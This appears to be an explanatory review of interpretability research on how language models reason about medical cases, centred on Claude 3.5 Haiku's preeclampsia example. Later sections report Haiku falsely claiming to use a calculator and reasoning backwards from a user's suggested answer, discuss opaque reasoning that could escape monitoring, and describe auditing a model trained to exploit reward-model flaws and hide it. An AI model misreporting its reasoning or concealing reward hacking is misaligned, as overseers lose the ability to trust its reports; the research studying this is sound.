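The features responded more to patient descriptions than to disease names. On average, fewer than three of the ten best features for a category were active on a bare label such as "acute myocardial infarction". In Haiku's preeclampsia group, by contrast, some features were most active on the disease's name.

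This is good evidence that models represent broad kinds of illness, but it is little evidence of how they choose between diagnoses. Heart failure and acute coronary syndrome, the two candidates in the breathlessness prompt, would both fall into the category of circulatory disease. The notes also included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so a model could often read the disease there, whereas Haiku had to infer preeclampsia from the symptoms.

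Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the representations affect what a model writes. They pushed the activity of three models towards the correct category while each model wrote a diagnosis for 1,624 notes. This added 1.1 correct diagnoses per hundred cases in one Qwen model and 2.3 in another. A Gemma model gained 1.2, though that gain could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). Random pushes did not help, and pushes towards the wrong category made the results worse.

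The gains are small, and the researchers had to supply the right category. They argue that a hospital could often do the same because it knows which department is using the model. The result shows that these directions can influence a diagnosis, but does not show that the model relies on them without intervention.

In a separate test, the models chose a category from a lettered list. Pushing towards the right category raised the probability of the right letter by about 4 to 7 percentage points in four of the Qwen models. In two of the large Gemma models, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so the paper's claim that all 11 models causally use these representations seems too strong.

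The effect also depended heavily on the layer. In one Qwen model, the researchers could read the category about equally well at two depths, but intervening at one changed the answer more than ten times as much as intervening at the other. Finding a diagnosis inside a model is therefore a poor guide to how much the diagnosis affects the output, which is a reason to run inhibition experiments on the headache, meningitis and breathlessness prompts.

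II-Medical-8B separated the categories internally better than any other model, but almost none of what it represented about the patients affected its answers. It gave the same letter for about 98% of notes and scored barely above chance.

### How the answer format matters

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied this gap between representation and answer in triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They gave three open models 60 short cases, each with the same patient description in two formats, one offering four lettered options and the other asking for a free-text reply.

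The answer format changed the results, but not in a consistent direction. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, got 55% right with lettered options and 72% in free text. Gemma 3 12B got 82% with the options and 72% in free text. Qwen3-8B also did slightly better with the options, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers tracked a few model features that respond to medical text in general. These features were active on the patient's description in both formats, but inactive in all 60 cases at the token where a model was about to choose a letter. At that token, most of the measured support for the letters came from features tied to the multiple-choice instructions.

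Some medical information remained despite the silence. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activity whether a case was an emergency. On the patient's description, it scored an AUC of at least 0.95 in every model. At the letter-choosing token, it still scored 0.87 and 0.84 in the two Gemma models, but only 0.53 in Qwen, which is close to guessing.

These measurements also do not establish what caused the errors. When the researchers altered features linked to the answer format in Gemma 3 4B, at most two of the 60 answers changed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore treat their medical features as a way to read the model's activity, and do not claim that the features control its decisions.

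An unfinished sentence, as used in the Haiku case study, is only one way to ask for a follow-up question. Haiku might represent preeclampsia just as strongly when choosing from a list of four questions, but the representation might have less influence on its choice. Testing this would require tracing both formats.

### Using new evidence

The four prompts given to Haiku present the whole case at once, but in practice a doctor asks a question, hears the answer and reconsiders. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. It used 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by clinicians. At five points in each conversation, the model had to rate the patient's urgency from 1 to 5.

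The researchers scored agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, with larger errors lowering the score more. Given a complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and giving them more of a conversation did not significantly improve their scores.

The first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), mostly determined the rating. Removing those turns changed the models' scores, and the change persisted through the later checkpoints. Removing later turns made almost no difference. Turning on the models' written reasoning did not fix the problem.

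The later turns did contain useful information. In 50 of the simulated conversations, models and three expert clinicians could decide when they had heard enough to give a rating. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30.

The models could also pick out some of this information when asked. Claude and GPT identified more warning signs in the most urgent cases than in the least urgent ones. Yet in the four open models, the geometric mean probability of the correct rating fell by a factor of roughly two to six as the conversation went on. Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models extract the evidence but fail to integrate it. They measured outputs and did not look for the cause inside the models.

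Rating urgency is a different task from choosing a question, so Haiku may not have the same weakness. But the preeclampsia prompt mentions the pregnancy in its opening words, and the pregnancy features were the strongest input to the diagnosis. That could reflect medical knowledge, the order of the information, or both. Researchers could put the blood pressure first and see whether the relative strength of the inputs changes. They could also have the user answer Haiku's question by saying that the woman's vision is normal, then check whether the preeclampsia features weaken before Haiku asks its next question.

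## What the case shows about unwritten reasoning

The argument that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned about the pregnant woman before answering runs roughly like this:

- Haiku represented preeclampsia, although the prompt never named it.
- The woman's symptoms produced that representation.
- The representation affected which question Haiku asked.
- So Haiku took an intermediate step between reading the case and answering, and took it within a forward pass.

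The evidence that Haiku represented preeclampsia depends less on the transcoder's accuracy than the rest of the argument does, because a feature's activation measures Haiku's own internal activity, regardless of how the transcoder then uses it. The main risk is that Anthropic's researchers mislabelled the features. They made labelling mistakes even with addition, where they could later check a feature against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. No one can check the preeclampsia features against every possible patient, and some might respond to something broader, such as any dangerous complication of late pregnancy. That would still be an intermediate concept, but a vaguer one than a diagnosis.

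The only evidence for the claim about the symptoms is the graph, because Lindsey and colleagues report no test in which they varied the patient's findings. The claim has to be true in a weak sense, since Haiku's only information about the patient came from the prompt. But Haiku might have guessed the disease almost entirely from the words "30 weeks gestation" in something that reads like an exam question.

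The step's effect on the answer has the best support, because suppressing the features changed the question that the original model asked. The step was also certainly unwritten, because "Visual" was the first word of Haiku's reply and the model had no earlier text in which to work out a diagnosis.

Together, these findings are good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate concept. They are much weaker evidence that Haiku weighed rival diagnoses, and weaker still that it reasons as a clinician does. Lindsey and colleagues come close to making that last claim when they write that the graph reveals "a process that mirrors clinical diagnostic thinking".

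### Choosing a question that separates two diseases

An example with invented numbers shows what weighing the diagnoses would involve. Suppose the woman has either preeclampsia (probability 0.8) or biliary disease (probability 0.2), and the doctor can ask about one of two symptoms.

| | Symptom A | Symptom B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of preeclampsia patients who have it | 90% | 40% |
| Share of biliary patients who have it | 80% | 5% |
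| Probability of preeclampsia after "yes" | 82% | 97% |
| Probability of preeclampsia after "no" | 67% | 72% |

Bayes' rule gives the lower two rows. For a "yes" to symptom A, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.82$$

A model that selects the symptom most closely tied to the leading disease will select A, but a "yes" will barely change the probability of that disease. B is the better symptom to ask about because biliary disease rarely causes it. A "no" to A would change the probability more than a "no" to B, but only 12% of these patients would answer "no" to A. On average, asking about B removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with about 0.01 for A (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss).

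Haiku's question about vision looks more like B, so a model that compared the two diseases could well have asked it.

However, a model that only followed associations in its training text could have asked the same question. How often medical writing mentions a symptom alongside a disease differs from how often patients with the disease have it. Doctors write about visual disturbances in preeclampsia because they are a warning sign. Haiku may have learned a good question from writers who had already compared the possible diagnoses.

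The graph can't show which rule Haiku used, because both predict a positive connection from preeclampsia to visual deficits. A comparison would need another connection as well, such as one from biliary features that suppresses the symptoms both diseases share. Lindsey and colleagues describe no such connection, but their method could easily miss one, because attribution graphs normally include only active features and a suppressed symptom would be inactive. They had the same problem elsewhere in the paper, when a graph could not explain why Haiku had failed to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions sooner. In the breathlessness case, they say they cannot tell whether Haiku compared the diagnoses.

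An experiment could distinguish the two rules by making migraine the alternative to preeclampsia. Migraine can also disturb vision, so a model that compared diagnoses should be less likely to ask about vision, while one that followed only the link from preeclampsia would still ask.

Clinical reasoning involves more than this comparison. Doctors also consider how dangerous each disease is and how each possible answer would change what they do, and they revise their view when the answer comes. The case study uses one unfinished sentence about one patient, so it tests very little of this.

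### What the transcoder may hide

The graph shows how the transcoder gets from symptoms to question, but Haiku may get there differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this problem in a toy network. The researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they knew how it worked. It takes two pairs of true-or-false inputs and determines whether exactly one input in each pair is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

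The cross-layer transcoder reproduced this network's behaviour perfectly without using any second-layer features. Some of its first-layer features each responded to a complete combination of inputs and produced the final answer directly. Anyone reading its graph would conclude that the network looked up the answer in one step.

The sparsity penalty favors early features that do the work of later ones. A feature's penalty increases with the length of everything it writes, treated as one long vector. If a feature writes equally strongly to *n* layers, that length grows only with √*n*, whereas using a separate feature at each layer would incur about *n* times the penalty of one.

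The researchers found signs of the same thing in Gemma-2-2B when it completed a well-known software licence from memory. One-layer transcoders suggested that the model combined general grammatical knowledge with memorisation, while cross-layer transcoders suggested almost pure memorisation. Nobody knows which is right, because real models have no known circuit to check the results against.

If anything, this bias makes the preeclampsia finding more credible, because an intermediate step appeared in the graph even though the transcoder's training favours leaving such steps out. The apparent shortcuts are more doubtful. The direct link from Dallas to Austin, for instance, could be a longer chain that the transcoder collapsed. The transcoder could also have left out a comparison between preeclampsia and biliary disease.

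A transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the original network doesn't use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one-layer transcoders to copy a network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the network treated that input like any other. Olah, an Anthropic researcher, presents this as a very preliminary result.

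Textbook cases of preeclampsia presumably recur in medical writing, so a transcoder might learn a feature for the standard case that Haiku lacks, and researchers could easily label it "preeclampsia". This seems less likely to explain the whole result, because some of the features respond most strongly to the disease's name and because suppressing the group changed Haiku's own output. Steps missing from the graph are probably the bigger danger here. Because the graph is incomplete, nobody can use it to show that Haiku did *not* compare the diagnoses.

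### From one answer to understanding

Queloz and Beckmann think the case justifies trust in this type of answer for this type of patient. They would not extend that trust further, because language models are what they call polyphonic, meaning that many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to each output in parallel. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day, and each new panel works from the notes of earlier ones. The jury must return one verdict, even though some jurors are experts and others count how often a name comes up.

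On their account, a model's answer deserves trust only if the model contains sound machinery for the task, the case at hand activates that machinery correctly, and the machinery controls the output. One of their examples is a small model trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Researchers recovered an accurate street map from its internal activity, yet it made impossible moves on detours because it lost track of where it was on the map. A medical model might similarly have good connections from preeclampsia to its symptoms but fail to activate them for a patient with an unusual history.

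The same reasoning also makes failures hard to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for the part responsible for a task. It found multiple circuits with little overlap, each able to perform the task. So if the preeclampsia features were inactive on some other case, we could not conclude that Haiku had only a crude shortcut for that case.

Their opponents, whom they call deflationists, hold that we should describe language models in statistical or mathematical terms, without words like "understanding". Queloz and Beckmann count the linguist Emily Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among them. On this view, a model is a complicated function from text to probabilities, and the preeclampsia features are part of how it calculates them.

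The invented example gives the deflationists some support, because a spreadsheet could produce the same answer and few people would say that it understood medicine. It could store those probabilities, calculate which disease was more likely and select symptom B. The spreadsheet would have an intermediate diagnosis, and it would also compare the two diseases, which no one has shown that Haiku does.

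Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor still has to decide which statistical patterns to trust. She needs to separate those that follow the causes and effects of the disease from those that follow surface wording. They argue that in making this distinction, she brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

They seem right that the doctor needs the distinction, but it is less clear that the distinction amounts to understanding. She could trust the spreadsheet within its range without believing that it understands anything. A deflationist and a believer in machine understanding could also agree on how to test whether Haiku deserves the same trust.

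### When written reasoning misleads

Having the model write down its reasoning may seem simpler than tracing a graph, but the written account isn't always accurate. Haiku's written rationale named preeclampsia, in agreement with the graph, but Lindsey and colleagues found other cases in which Haiku's account of its own work was wrong.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, one set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to calculate and to explain calculations by different processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text.

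The written steps can also be wrong when they come before the answer. Haiku cannot directly compute the cosine of 23,423. On one prompt it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Another prompt asked for five times the cosine, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 to report a cosine of 0.8. Suppressing the features involved in this backward step moved Haiku away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggestion changed the steps it wrote. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku doing the calculation it described.

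Lindsey and colleagues call these examples somewhat artificial, and they could not rule out calculations that their method did not detect. Still, the model's account of its addition sounds as plausible as its rationale about preeclampsia, and we can distinguish the two only with evidence from inside the model.

### How many steps fit without writing

Tests of unwritten reasoning usually ask questions that require a model to find one fact and use it to find another. A model can also answer these questions correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because the actress and the country often appear together, so the researchers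 excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The preeclampsia prompt would probably fail that filter, since pregnancy, high blood pressure and visual disturbances appear together so often.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models on made-up facts to avoid shortcuts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two made-up facts, but they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one.

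*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) reports tests with real facts, using questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly without writing any reasoning. The much older GPT-4 managed 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. There is a small chance that the Gemini scores are too high, because the model's reasoning cannot be turned off and some of it may have gone undetected.

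Claude 3.5 Haiku did very badly on the two-step questions, but these differed from the Dallas and preeclampsia tasks, where its graphs show two-step routes. Greenblatt deliberately avoided facts that a model could retrieve almost automatically. The choice of facts made a large difference: Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-step questions about better-known facts. The link between Dallas and Texas is very familiar, and a textbook case of preeclampsia is probably almost as familiar. The medical example therefore shows that Haiku could take an unwritten step when the facts were familiar, but it gives little reason to expect the same with a rare disease.

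Diagnosis may also need fewer consecutive steps than it seems to. The model can process the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the pain at the same time, then infer the disease and one of its other signs. Greenblatt found that models were better at looking up several facts in parallel and adding them than at chaining the same number of facts.

The network's design limits how long such a chain can be. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers, and only a written token can carry results from the top back to the bottom. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest sequence of basic operations a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest model measured to 11,662 in the largest.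 These are operations like adding two numbers, so the figures can't be converted into a number of medical inferences.

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound for the largest model. This helps explain why Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions rose from 18% to 34% when Greenblatt added filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, to the prompt. The filler could hardly have lengthened the chain of operations, so it probably let the model do more work in parallel.

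The limit has risen slowly so far. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that their version of the measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But they warn that designs which pass internal activity from one token to the next without turning it into words could greatly increase the depth. A model built that way might work through a whole differential diagnosis and write down only the question.

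### What an audit could miss

If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a method that reveals this reasoning becomes more valuable for safety. Lindsey and colleagues tried their method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers, and not to disclose that it does so. One feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested. When they suppressed that feature and others like it, one of the model's odd habits, adding an extra rhyme about the task to its poems, fell from about 48% of responses to 12%.

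Lindsey and colleagues knew about the hidden goal before they started, though. An auditor would usually have to look for a problem without knowing what it was. The researchers say there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the important computation, and they conclude that finding nothing should only very modestly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the auditor's method would detect a real problem 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If a search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. A hospital that examined graphs of its model's answers and found no unsound shortcuts would similarly have only weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.
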